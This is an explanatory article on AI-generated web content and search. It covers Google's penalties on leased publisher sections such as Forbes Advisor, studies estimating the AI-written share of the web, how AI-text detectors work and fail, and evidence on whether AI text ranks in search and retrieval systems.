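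Forbes Advisor's search traffic began to collapse in mid-September 2024. Neither Forbes nor Google had commented publicly by the end of the month, according to PPC Land's *Forbes Advisor faces significant drop in Google search rankings* (2024). In November, Google extended its rule to cover such pages even when the host site supervised them. Google then removed Forbes Advisor from its index, according to *Google Tightens Site Reputation Abuse Policy* by SISTRIX, another seller of SEO software.

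Other news brands lost rankings too. Tobitt (2024), in *Google search change hits publisher Black Friday e-commerce revenue*, lists CNN Underscored, the Wall Street Journal's Buy Side and The Sun's shopping pages among the sections affected. Most had their own address within the site and their own staff, which made them easy for Google to recognise and penalise separately. CNN Underscored told readers that its editors worked independently of the newsroom.

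People in the industry disagreed about whether the publishers deserved the penalties. The content strategist Deborah Carver told Tobitt that they were professionals earning money from their work, as publishers do. Robi Buckley, whose company runs independent sports sites, welcomed the penalties and complained of publishers reviewing products "without actually reviewing them". Barry Adams, who advises news sites on search, thought some of the leased sections deserved to be penalised but said that Google had also penalised reviews by staff writers who had used the products. If he is right, Google penalised some of the hands-on reviews that search engines are supposed to reward.

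Forbes told at least one freelancer that it would stop using freelancers for its product-review section, Forbes Vetted, and an editor blamed Google's site reputation abuse policy, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Forbes Fires Freelancers Over Google's Site Reputation Abuse Policy* (2024). Forbes Advisor laid off most of its public relations team. By May 2025 it had regained nearly 4 million of its 24 million monthly visits. BuzzStream credits Forbes Advisor's links for the recovery, partly because the categories with the most links recovered the most traffic (a correlation of 0.77). But bigger categories tend to have more links and more traffic, and for individual pages the correlation was only 0.14. Google stopped applying the policy's penalties in Europe on 30 August 2026, according to Stanciuc's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (2026). Montti's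 *Google Updates Site Reputation Abuse Policy* (2026) describes a replacement that can rank a section separately from the rest of its site.

### What still costs money

Language models have made text, translations and invented reviewers almost free. 404 Media paid $365.63 for an AI-run news site that automatically published dozens of articles. Competitors can buy the same thing, so it gives a publisher little advantage. A domain with ten years of honest links, or a section on the Forbes website, gives a larger advantage because not every publisher can have one.

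In *The Billion-Dollar World of Parasite SEO*, Lofgren says that owners of trusted sites typically expect about half of the revenue or profit, and that one tenant reportedly promised a major media brand $1 million just to get started. At Marketplace's 71 cents a visit, a tenant giving up half the revenue would pay about 35 cents per visit for the host's reputation, which is more than a bulk publisher pays for an entire page.

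AI could reduce some of these costs. A model can draft a survey or write 500 pitches to reporters, though reporters may stop reading pitches if they get too many. Pages also need less reputation to rank for rare queries, so cheaply made ones can still attract visitors there. Lucrative queries are more competitive, and the aftermath of the penalties suggests that reputation matters a lot for them. Adams told Tobitt that once the news brands had dropped out, mass-produced and probably AI-generated pages took over many shopping results. That is one consultant's impression, but it is consistent with those pages having previously lost to better-connected sites, whether or not those sites had tested anything.

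## How much of the web is written by AI, and who publishes it?

Adams could give only an impression of what had replaced the news brands, because web pages don't reliably identify their writers. To estimate how much text is AI-written, researchers have to run detection software on large samples. Their estimates for 2026 range from 10% to 50%, largely because they counted different things.

Four of these studies used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center data essay by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), found signs of AI writing on 10% of English-language pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, by Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), estimated the share at about 24% for pages in all languages. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite, put it at 50%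 for new articles. He and Govindan studied whole sites and classified 20.9% of the newest as AI-dominant, meaning that most of their informational prose is AI-written.

| Study | What it counted | Languages | What qualified as AI | Corrected for detector errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All pages, July 2026 | English | Written or substantially edited by AI | No | 10% |
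| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated pages published since ChatGPT | English | Written or substantially edited by AI | No | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 | All | Written or edited by AI | Yes | 24% |
| Graphite | New articles, early 2026 | English | Mostly AI text | No | 50% |
| He and Govindan | Sites first archived in early 2026 | English | Most prose on the site AI-written | No | 20.9% |

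The AI share is higher among new web pages than among all pages, because the web holds decades of pages written before language models could have produced them. By mid-2025, the share had reached 35% among newly archived English-language websites, according to *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026). The measured share also depends on whether a study samples pages or sites, because a content farm with 20,000 posts has 20,000 chances to enter a sample of pages but only one to enter a sample of sites.

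### How detectors work

A detector gives a text a score, and the researcher picks a cut-off above or below which the text counts as AI-written. These studies mainly used two detectors, which work quite differently.

Pangram is a classifier. The company behind it trained a language model on texts labelled as human, AI-edited or AI-generated, and the model learned which patterns go with each label. The company sells one version and gives away a smaller one, Open Pangram.

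Binoculars needs no labelled examples. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their text is usually less surprising to another language model than human text is. The standard measure of this surprise is called perplexity. Some subjects are surprising whoever writes about them, though, so Binoculars uses a pair of models and calculates

$$B(x) = \frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}(x)}{\log \mathrm{XPPL}(x)}$$

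where $\mathrm{PPL}(x)$ is the perplexity of the text $x$ for one model, and $\mathrm{XPPL}(x)$, the cross-perplexity, measures how surprising the two models find each other's predictions for the same passage. A low score suggests AI, because the text is no more surprising than a model's own choices would have been.

Binoculars can mistake famous texts for AI writing, since language models have practically memorised them. He and Govindan's system, which uses Binoculars, flagged a site that hosts the Bible. Binoculars is also less reliable on short texts. In one test that He and Govindan cite, it missed 4% of AI texts of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) but 20% of those with 128 tokens. Many product descriptions are shorter than that.

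Open Pangram has different weaknesses. Visokay and colleagues ran it on pages archived before 2022, when almost nobody was publishing AI text, and it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. These errors clustered on particular sites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates. Open Pangram also missed nearly two-thirds of the AI texts in a non-English test set.

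The two detectors differ most on mixed writing. On essays and scientific texts that people wrote with a language model, Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%. A study that uses Open Pangram will therefore count many more of these mixed pages as AI-written than one that uses Binoculars.

Commercial detectors are more accurate than open-source ones. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago research brief, reports near-zero error rates for Pangram's paid product, while open-source tools mislabelled up to 78% of human texts. When Visokay and colleagues ran a newer paid version on 20,100 pages from before 2022, it flagged two. But He and Govindan estimate that classifying 100,000 sites with the paid product would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. Companies can also change their detectors without notice, as the research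 group Epoch AI points out, so a good test result applies only to the version tested.

### Why a small error rate can spoil a count

Even if a detector rarely flags human writing, many of its flags can be wrong when AI writing is rare. He and Govindan give an example in which 5% of sites are AI-dominant and the detector has a false positive rate of 1%, meaning it wrongly flags 1% of the other sites. If the detector catches all 50 AI-dominant sites out of 1,000, it also wrongly flags 9.5 of the other 950. About one in six of its 59.5 flags is therefore wrong.

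In general, if a share $\pi$ of sites is AI-dominant, the detector catches a share $s$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then the proportion of flags that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)f}{\pi s + (1-\pi)f}$$

If the detector in the example had a false positive rate of 4.5%, as Open Pangram did on old English pages, almost half of its flags would be wrong. A detector's flags also become more reliable as AI text spreads. At the original 1% rate, only about one flag in 34 would be wrong if a quarter of sites were AI-dominant.

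Researchers can correct for these errors if they know how large they are. A detector flags a share $r = \pi s + (1-\pi)f$ of everything it reads, so

$$\pi = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose a detector catches 72% of AI pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of human ones. If it flags 20% of a sample, the corrected share of AI pages is 23%, because the AI pages it missed outnumber the human pages it wrongly flagged by nearly two to one. If it had flagged only 4.5% of the sample, the corrected share would be zero. This correction improves the total but doesn't show which flags were wrong.

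A stricter cut-off wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more AI texts. In a benchmark that He and Govindan cite, lowering the false positive rate of the detector Binoculars from 5% to 1% raised the share of AI texts it missed from 20% to 27%.

### A quarter of pages or a tenth?

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026, keeping only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. They ran Open Pangram on all of them and Binoculars on those containing English. They used the snapshots from before 2022 to measure how often each detector wrongly flagged different kinds of page as AI-written, and collections of known AI text to measure how much it missed. A statistical model combined the detector results and these error rates into an estimate for each snapshot.

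By this estimate, the AI share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026. In the August 2026 snapshot, the share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English, though the second figure is less reliable because Open Pangram performs poorly in other languages.

The study also sorted domains by PageRank, a score based on links. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most linked group, a few hundred domains such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages in the least linked group, which holds 90% of all domains. The two least linked groups accounted for 79% of the increase since December 2021. This fits with AI text being easy to produce and links being hard to get, but most of these domains aren't content farms. They include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking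 service in Louisville and a pizza restaurant. If a business like these uses ChatGPT to tidy up a page, that page counts toward the total just as a page of fake reviews does.

The study's range for its overall estimate, 22.9% to 24.4%, understates the uncertainty. A detector may flag more pages than it used to because AI text has become more common or because the detector has become worse at recognising human text, and the number of flags alone doesn't show which. The researchers assumed that the detectors' accuracy changed only once, after 2021. Reasonable variations on their model gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. But in a small pilot that let accuracy change from one snapshot to the next, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, and the model fitted the data about equally well. The main model may also slightly overestimate AI text, since it finds about 2% in December 2021, when there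 was hardly any.

Bestvater and colleagues used the same detector, Open Pangram, on 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots. Their figure is 10%, while the other study's figure for English pages is 32.8%, so the gap is wider than a comparison with that study's 24% suggests.

Much of the gap comes from pages with very little text. Only 58% of the pages in Common Crawl have the 500 characters of main text that Visokay and colleagues required. The rest are mostly login screens, menus and short notices. If the same share of English pages is long enough, and none of the shorter ones count as AI-written, then 32.8% of the longer pages is about 19% of all English pages. The Pew study also ran the detector on all the text in the body of a page, whereas Visokay and colleagues first removed menus and footers, which could dilute the signs of AI writing. They calculate that the same detector would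 flag between 13% and 19% of pages if they included every English page and removed no text. They say this range brackets Pew's 10%, but 10% is below it, so at least three percentage points remain unexplained.

The rest may come from the cut-off. The Pew Research Center reports that about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT scored above its cut-off, compared with 4.5% of old English pages in the other study. Some of that difference arises because Visokay and colleagues deliberately oversampled heavily linked sites, where Open Pangram makes more mistakes. But a stricter cut-off at Pew would also produce this difference, and it would miss more AI pages. Pew chose its cut-off to match the results of Pangram's commercial product, and the two agreed on 96% of pages. Most of that agreement is on pages that both classified as human. Pew's measure of agreement beyond chance, 0.61, implies that each detector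 classified as human roughly a third of the pages the other flagged as AI.

The higher estimate is probably more relevant to people who read articles, because it excludes pages with little to read. Both studies found AI text about twice as often on .com pages as on .org pages, and much less often on university and government sites.

Pew's other figure, 35% of pages published since ChatGPT's release, is based on fewer pages. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, so at most about 1,500 pages in the July sample were dated. Dated pages are probably more often news stories and blog posts than business contact pages. The 35% therefore applies to dated pages, which are roughly the sort that affiliates publish, and not to everything new on the web.

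### Have new articles levelled off?

Graphite ran three commercial detectors on 55,400 English-language articles, including listicles, from Common Crawl. It used only pages that had a publication date and code marking them as articles. A year after ChatGPT's release, 36% of new articles were mostly AI-generated. The share reached 49.6% in early 2025 and has stayed near that level since. It was 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

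All three detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of articles dated before ChatGPT. With half of the articles AI-written, so few false positives have little effect on the estimate. Graphite also tested the detectors on articles it had generated with three recent models, and each detector missed fewer than 2% on average. But nobody had edited those test articles, so the count could be missing AI drafts that people revised. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* also notes that when people use AI to outline or rewrite, the distinction between human and AI writing is less clear than it appears in the chart.

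This plateau is hard to reconcile with the accelerating growth that Visokay and colleagues estimated. If the AI-written share of new pages is steady, the share of all pages should grow more and more slowly. Suppose the web replaces a fifth of its pages every year and half of the new ones are AI-written. The overall share would then rise by about 9 points a year when it is at 5%, but by only 6 when it is at 20%.

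Both could still be right if AI text is now spreading mainly outside articles, for instance in product descriptions and on small businesses' pages. Owners may also be using AI to rewrite old pages, which raises the overall share without producing new articles. Or the detectors' accuracy may have changed again since 2022, which would appear in the model's results as a change in the amount of AI text. Graphite suspects that articles levelled off because publishers found that AI ones did badly in search. It didn't ask any publishers for its study, and it advises companies on this kind of marketing.

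### Counting whole sites

Someone deciding whether to trust a review site cares more about how the publisher works than about any one page. DeGenTWeb, a system by He and Govindan, therefore classifies whole sites. It extracts the main text of each page, then discards pages that are too short, aren't really prose or mostly repeat other pages on the site. If 15 pages remain, it runs the detector Binoculars on each. A simple classifier then uses nine percentiles of the scores, from the 10th to the 90th, to label the site as AI-dominant or not. If a single source wrote most of a site, the detector's correct verdicts should eventually outnumber its mistakes.

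The researchers trained and tested the system on sites whose origin they knew. For human writing, they used 10,000 sites archived in 2014. For AI writing, they copied 1,172 of those sites and had language models write new text for each page from a short description of the original. They also built 84 sites with commercial AI website builders.

In nine out of ten trials, the system wrongly flagged no more than 0.12% of the human sites and missed no more than 1.5% of the AI ones. It missed slightly more of the AI sites from the website builders (2.2% and 2.6%). When it checked only one page per site instead of 15, it missed 15.2% of the AI sites. It seldom flagged sites where a language model had only polished human text, so the count mostly covers sites written by AI.

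The researchers then classified 117,069 sites from Common Crawl, dating each by the oldest of its sampled pages. The share of AI-dominant sites was 2.0% for late 2022, 25.0% for the first half of 2025 and 20.9% for the first half of 2026, though the last group contains only 2,839 sites. Across all years, including those before ChatGPT, the share was 7.3%. At a false positive rate of 0.12%, fewer than one in 60 of the sites flagged as AI-dominant should be flagged wrongly, if recent human-written sites resemble those from 2014.

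The drop after early 2025 probably happened because DeGenTWeb misses text from newer models, not because publishers lost interest. In September 2026 the researchers made 67 new sites with Wix, one of the website builders they had used before, and DeGenTWeb missed all of them. It also missed every test site written by GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or Kimi K3, whose text gets Binoculars scores similar to those of human writing. The commercial version of Pangram correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a test that included the new Wix sites, so the text is still detectable, but not with the affordable tool. In a separate sample, Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram had flagged. For these reasons, He and Govindan treat their figures as lower bounds, and those for 2026 are probably much too low.

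Between February and August 2025, they also entered 10,000 how-to queries into Bing, using titles from the advice site wikiHow, and collected the top 20 results for each. Of the 18,169 sites that had enough text to classify, 13.6% were AI-dominant. At least one such site appeared in the top ten for 43.8% of queries, and in the top 20 for 63.5%.

AI-dominant sites appeared about six times each on average, which comes to some 15,000 of the 200,000 results, or one in 13. The true figure is probably higher, because more than two-thirds of the sites in the results had too few suitable pages to classify, and the study counted none of them as AI-dominant.

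Bing ranked the AI-dominant sites almost as high as the others, with a median position of 12 against 11. This comparison only covers sites that reached the top 20, so it can't show how many Bing kept out. The searches are also more than a year old, and they were for how-to instructions rather than product recommendations.

### Who publishes AI-dominant sites?

He and Govindan had a language model sort the sites by their main purpose, using a few pages from each. Their counts cover sites from both Common Crawl and Bing, and give these shares:

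| Main purpose | AI-dominant sites | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a service | 35.5% | 29.0% |
| Editorial | 29.1% | 23.0% |
| Online shop | 14.2% | 9.7% |
| Affiliate | 9.8% | 6.4% |
| Selling software | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Personal or organisational | 2.3% | 20.3% |
| Other | 5.7% | 8.4% |

Affiliate sites are more common among AI-dominant sites than among others, but they make up only about a tenth of AI-dominant sites. If that proportion holds for the newest sites, AI-dominant affiliate sites were about 2% of new sites in early 2026, not counting those the detector missed. Some editorial sites also earn commissions, so the number with affiliate links is probably higher. Even so, estimates of AI text on the web as a whole are a poor measure of affiliate spam, because the largest group of AI-dominant sites belongs to businesses such as plumbers, heating contractors and clinics, which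 mostly want customers to book an appointment.

In the Common Crawl sample, 79.6% of AI-dominant sites had a clear financial incentive to attract visitors, compared with 59.9% of the others. The two groups hardly differed in Bing's results, possibly because sites that rank for how-to queries tend to be commercial anyway. AI-dominant affiliate sites also made less effort to keep their readers. Only 1.4% used newsletter or similar audience-building tools, compared with 5.4% of other affiliate sites.

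About two-thirds of the AI-dominant sites in Bing's results were on domains that had a page in the Internet Archive from before 2023. Some of these domains had been nearly empty or dormant for years, which was much rarer among other sites. CGS.org, for example, once belonged to a nonprofit called the Center for Governmental Studies and now hosts blog posts on anything from the weather to tattoos. This is consistent with publishers buying used domains, although the study didn't trace any sales.

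Other publishers kept their existing sites but switched to AI writing. On 883 of the older sites, Binoculars flagged 5.4% of pages from before ChatGPT and 65.3% of later ones. One car-maintenance site began each of its newer guides with a stray formatting marker, the kind chatbots put before computer code, so apparently nobody had checked the pages before publishing them. Sites that switched also seem to have published faster. Among sites with a steady record before ChatGPT, the typical AI-dominant site had 2.3 times as many newly archived pages afterwards, compared with 0.7 times for the typical other site.

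A single owner often runs several such sites. Google's advertising service gives each publisher an account number, which appears in the page's code. Of the AI-dominant sites with an account number, 17.3% shared it with another site in the study, about twice the rate for the other sites. Common ownership is probably more widespread than this, because the study compared only a sample of sites and an owner can open several accounts.

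Some sites have no visible source of income. The researchers found 32 identical-looking sites, on subjects such as jewellery and science, that had no advertisements or affiliate links. All 32 linked to sites in SAPE, a Russian network whose customers pay for links to raise their search rankings.

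## Does AI-written text rank as well as human writing?

In He and Govindan's how-to searches on Bing, AI-dominant sites ranked almost as high as other sites. The studies of Google, mostly by companies that sell search-marketing tools or advice, find AI-written pages throughout the top results, but slightly fewer near the top. It is much harder to tell whether Google ranks these pages lower because AI wrote them.

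### Pages that already rank

Ahrefs ran the largest recent study, using an AI detector that is one of its own products. In June 2026 it collected a million results, the top ten for each of 100,000 searches. It had copies of about 300,000 of these pages, and half of those had at least 350 words, the minimum for the detector. The study's figures therefore describe only about 15% of the results.

*Google Doesn't Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* (Law, 2026) reports that 9% of the pages in the top three were at least 80% AI text. The share rose slowly, from 8.4% at position 1 to 11.7% at position 10. If Ahrefs judged equal numbers of pages at each position, the average position was 5.8 for pages with at least 80% AI text and 5.4 for pages with less than 20%.

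A year earlier, Ahrefs had found an even smaller difference. *AI-Generated Content Does Not Hurt Your Google Rankings (600,000 Pages Analyzed)* (Ong, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.011 between a page's share of AI text and its position in the top 20, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The 2026 figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.04, so the two studies hardly conflict. In both, AI text accounts for less than 1% of the variation in position.

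Detector errors may have made the measured correlation weaker in 2025. The detector classified only 13.5% of pages as purely human. Ong attributes this to people using AI for tasks such as checking grammar, but many pages in Google's results are older than ChatGPT, so the detector probably also labelled some human sentences as AI. Random errors of this kind push a correlation towards zero.

The agency Graphite found a steeper drop in the share of AI text toward the top of the results. For *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, it collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 searches in June 2025 and kept the English-language articles and listicles. Its detector classified 14% of them as mostly AI text, but only 7% of those at position 1. In a separate test, the detector had wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of AI ones. If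 its error rates were the same here, the corrected shares are about 10% overall and 3% at position 1.

Graphite also took searches that returned both kinds of article, picked one of each at random, and compared their rankings. The human-written articles tended to rank higher, and the difference was very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.000001). This comparison is fairer because both articles competed for the same search, but they could still come from very different sites.

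*AI Content & Search*, an older Graphite study, covered 2,200 searches in ten subject categories. Articles that were at least 90% AI text made up about 3% of the results overall and 8% in commerce, the highest share of any category. About a fifth of the commerce articles were more than half AI text. The study is undated but almost certainly describes work from May 2024, because Graphite's 2025 study mentions an analysis from that month with the same detector and the same headline figure (12% of articles were mostly AI text).

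AI text was therefore already most common in the category closest to affiliate marketing. The study may have understated this, because it used searches that bring visitors to the biggest sites in each category. That probably left out many of the rare queries that bulk publishers prefer.

The 2024 study is less convincing on rank. For each search, Graphite compared the highest-ranked human article with the highest-ranked AI one. The best human article was in the top five half of the time, and the best AI article was on the second page half of the time. But a gap like this would appear even if Google ordered its results at random. If five human articles and one AI article are placed at random in 20 positions, the best human article will be at position 3.5 on average and the AI article at 10.5, because there are five chances for a human article to rank high and only one for an AI article. Graphite's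 2025 comparison avoids this problem by drawing one article of each kind.

### Pages that never get that far

A study of top results misses the pages that Google kept out of them, so Ahrefs took a second sample from its own database, with one page per site. About 100,000 of these pages were long enough to classify. Ahrefs counted a page as indexed if it found any trace of the page in Google's results. By this measure, Google had indexed 49% of the pages with less than 20% AI text and 40% of those with at least 80%.

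Most of that gap appears at low levels of AI text. Google had indexed 43% of the pages with 20% to 50% AI text, and the rate barely changed above 50% (40.7% and then 40.4%). A filter aimed at AI-written pages would presumably reduce indexing most among the pages with the most AI text.

Ahrefs had Google Search Console data, which shows site owners their impressions and clicks, for a third sample of about 81,000 pages. Pages with less than half AI text got two to three times as many impressions as the rest.

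This large gap in impressions can exist with almost no gap in position. Suppose publishers put out 1,000 human pages and 1,000 AI pages, and Google ranks 100 of the human pages and 40 of the AI pages in its top ten, with both kinds spread evenly across the positions. A study of the top ten would find no correlation between AI text and position, even though the human pages were two and a half times as likely to get in. Ong's 0.011 therefore doesn't rule out that AI text hurts rankings.

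Graphite found that 14% of ranking articles are AI-generated, and contrasts this with its finding that about half of new articles are. The comparison exaggerates the disadvantage of AI-written text, because human-written articles from before ChatGPT still rank. If half of the ranking articles were that old, AI-generated articles would make up 28% of the newer ones.

### Twenty new websites

Khromova (2026), in *How AI-generated content performs in search*, describes an experiment by SE Ranking, another seller of SEO software. The company bought 20 new domains, each for a different subject, and found 100 how-to queries for each. The queries averaged about 106 searches a month. The company's own AI writing tool produced an article for every query with one click, and nobody edited the results. The company published all 2,000 articles on 5 and 6 November 2024, without images, links between pages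 or any promotion.

Google indexed 71% of the articles within 36 days. In that time they got about 122,000 impressions but only 244 clicks, or about one click for every eight articles. Few ranked high enough to attract more clicks, and only 18 of the 2,000 target queries had an article in Google's top ten on desktop computers. The shopping site, which was closest in subject to an affiliate blog, did not reach the top 100 for any of its queries.

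Impressions kept growing until about three months after publication. Then, around 3 February 2025, the share of pages in the top 100 fell from 28% to 3%. Khromova gives running totals, which keep rising after a collapse, so monthly averages show the change more clearly.

| Time since publication | Impressions per month | Clicks per month |
|---|---|---|
| First 2.5 months | 211,000 | 313 |
| 2.5 to 6 months | 51,000 | 80 |
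| 6 to 16 months | 39,000 | 32 |

After 16 months, the 2,000 articles had received 1,381 clicks. At the illustrative rate of half a cent per visit, affiliate links would have earned less than $7, and the 20 domains alone probably cost around $200 a year.

By then Google still had about two-thirds of the pages in its index, but few on sensitive subjects. Search Engine Land's *How AI-generated content performs in Google Search*, by SE Ranking's head of marketing, says only 9 of the 100 finance articles and 14 of the 100 health articles remained. It also reports that the share of pages in the top 100 rose to 20% after a Google spam update in August 2025, a partial recovery that Khromova's summary plays down.

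SE Ranking's experiment had no control group of 2,000 human-written articles on 20 similar new domains, so the collapse may have had little to do with AI. New sites without links, images or known authors might lose their first rankings even if people wrote the articles.

In 2024, SE Ranking used its established blog to publish six articles that its AI tool had drafted and its staff had revised and checked. In about a year, these articles received nearly 2,400 clicks, more than the 2,000 unedited articles got in 16 months, and three of the six were in Google's top ten. But one article accounted for 70% of those clicks, and the blog had a reputation and links that the new domains lacked, so the comparison doesn't show how much the editing helped, if at all.

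In March 2026 the company added new AI-written articles to eight of the 20 sites. Search Engine Land reports that impressions rose from 458 in February to 7,750 in March on the business site, and from 19 to 356 on the law site. Most of the increase went to the old articles. These are early figures from hand-picked sites, and Search Engine Land doesn't compare them with figures for the 12 sites that got no new articles. Still, the old articles recovered when the sites added more AI text, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Google had identified them as AI-written and demoted them for it.

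### "Mount AI"

Practitioners had seen this rise and fall on many other sites. The search consultant Glenn Gabe named it "Mount AI", after the shape of the traffic chart. The chart for Listicler, the software review site that lost nearly all its impressions within three days, was especially steep.

Lily Ray, a consultant who helps companies recover from changes to Google's rankings, tracked more than 220 sites in *It Works Until It Doesn't* (2026). Companies selling AI content tools had named these sites as customers, or the sites had said so themselves. In the typical sequence she describes, a site adds pages quickly for six to twelve months, its search traffic peaks around three to six months from the peak in pages, and it loses most of the gain within another year. By May 2026, 54% of the sites had lost at least 30% of their peak traffic, and 22% had lost at least 75%. Peec AI, the company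 Yesilyurt works for, found the same pattern at 36% of the brands in one AI content tool's success stories.

These percentages would be above zero even if AI text did no harm. Any site whose traffic goes up and down is below its peak most of the time, and companies tend to advertise their customers when traffic is high. Ray lists other possible causes, including competition, seasonal demand and changes the owners made to their sites, and she doesn't claim that the tools caused the losses. Measuring how much AI text contributed would require following similar sites that grew just as quickly with human writers.

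Law, however, saw no sudden fall in impressions for pages with a lot of AI text. Both observations could be accurate. If some sites collapse in different months while others are still climbing, the average across all of them can stay level. Ahrefs also looked only at pages still online, whereas Ray found that many companies had deleted the pages featured in their success stories.

Dan Taylor, of the search agency SALT.agency, writes in Search Engine Journal that Google gives new pages a temporary boost for freshness and tests a sample of them in its results. When the boost wears off, he says, the sample has to meet a quality threshold, and if it doesn't, the rest of the site's new pages rank poorly too. Google hasn't confirmed this explanation, but it fits the three-month collapse at SE Ranking. It would also apply to human writing. A content farm that hired 500 freelancers could see the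 same rise and fall, only more slowly and at greater expense.

### Does Google penalise AI text itself?

AI-written pages could rank lower even if Google ignored who wrote them. Visokay and colleagues found more than twice as much AI text in the least linked group of sites as in the most linked group, and Google rewards links. Suppose Google lets 40% of pages from established sites into its top ten and 5% of pages from new sites, whoever wrote them. If AI-written pages were more often on new sites, a smaller share of them would reach the top ten.

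| Type of site | AI-written pages in the top ten | Human-written pages in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 40 of 100 | 360 of 900 |
| New | 25 of 500 | 25 of 500 |
| Both together | 65 of 600 (11%) | 385 of 1,400 (28%) |

On either type of site, AI and human pages do equally well. When the two types are combined, human pages seem to do two and a half times better, but only because more of them are on established sites. The age of a site and the effort put into a page can distort the comparison in the same way. A publisher who spends five minutes on a page, for example, probably hasn't taken photographs or checked facts either. Law thinks low quality is the most likely explanation for his results.

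Bulk publishers choose rare queries because few pages compete for them, so these studies may overstate how well AI-written pages would rank against strong competition.

Separating these influences would take an experiment. SearchPilot, which sells tests that change some pages on a site and leave others alone, reports that adding AI-generated text to a customer's pages increased search traffic, even when the text was labeled as AI-written. Because both groups of pages belong to the same site, its age and reputation can't explain the result. But such a test shows the benefit of adding text, and human-written text might have provided that benefit too.

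The closest study to a direct comparison predates ChatGPT. Reisenbichler, Reutterer and colleagues (2022), in *Frontiers*, used a language model to draft text designed to rank well in search for websites' landing pages, the pages where visitors from a search arrive. People then revised the drafts. In field experiments in two industries, the revised drafts ranked higher than texts by human writers, including SEO specialists. The study shows that text that began as a machine's draft could rank well at the time. It doesn't show how unedited drafts would rank now that Google has changed its systems several times and any competitor can produce similar text.

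Whether Google penalises AI text itself or only bad pages matters most to a publisher who edits. If Google reacts to missing evidence, repetition and a lack of links, someone who tests six air purifiers and has a model write up the measurements should have little to fear. A publisher who posts raw AI drafts is likely to do badly in either case. The available evidence favours the view that Google penalises bad pages, but no public study has put human and AI versions of the same affiliate pages on matched sites and followed them for a year.

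### Laboratory tests that favour AI text

Some of the software used in search may even rank machine-written text above human writing. A keyword method such as BM25 scores a page by how often the query's words appear in it, and gives rare words more weight. A neural retriever turns the query and the passage each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and scores the passage by how well the two lists match. It can match "earbuds for jogging" with a page about running headphones, even though the two share no important words.

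In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested whether neural retrievers treat human and AI text alike. They had the language model Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and about 110,000 Wikipedia passages, then mixed the rewrites with the originals. The researchers and their colleagues compared a sample of pairs without knowing which version was which, and judged both versions equally relevant to the query in nearly every pair. The neural retrievers still tended to rank the rewrites higher. BM25 tended to rank the originals higher, but showed no clear bias when ChatGPT did the rewriting.

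One proposed cause is perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, which some AI detectors also use. Neural retrievers usually start out as language models, so they might give predictable text higher scores. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 rewrite the same documents at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. At lower temperatures the text became more predictable, and a retriever gave it higher scores.

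They then estimated the size of the effect with a statistical method that, in this simple form, amounts to

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{\bar{R}_{\mathrm{AI}} - \bar{R}_{\mathrm{human}}}{\bar{P}_{\mathrm{AI}} - \bar{P}_{\mathrm{human}}}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average relevance score and $\bar{P}$ the average perplexity of each kind of text. The effect was weak, and statistically significant in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset. The formula also credits perplexity with the whole difference in scores. If a rewrite scores higher because it is better organised, the method will still attribute the gain to predictability.

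Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested the idea more directly by checking whether a retriever gives the higher score to whichever version is more predictable to that same retriever. It did so about half the time, as it would by chance. They also compared retrievers at different stages of training and found that the preference for AI text often appeared late, when the retrievers were trained on MS MARCO, a large public collection of queries paired with passages that people had marked as relevant.

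The table shows how often each system ranked a relevant human-written or AI-written abstract first, when Llama 2 wrote the AI versions. The figures for Contriever come from Xion and Nejdl, and the others from Dai and colleagues.

| System | Human original first | AI rewrite first |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 26.7% | 21.0% |
| ANCE (neural) | 15.3% | 24.7% |
| Contriever (neural) before MS MARCO | 27.7% | 22.7% |
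| Contriever after MS MARCO | 24.0% | 31.0% |
| monoT5 (neural, reorders BM25's results) | 19.7% | 39.7% |

Different training data can reverse which version ranks higher. When Xion and Nejdl trained Contriever on human-written Wikipedia passages instead, it ranked the human version first almost three times as often as the AI version. It tended to rank the AI version higher after they trained it on AI rewrites of those passages.

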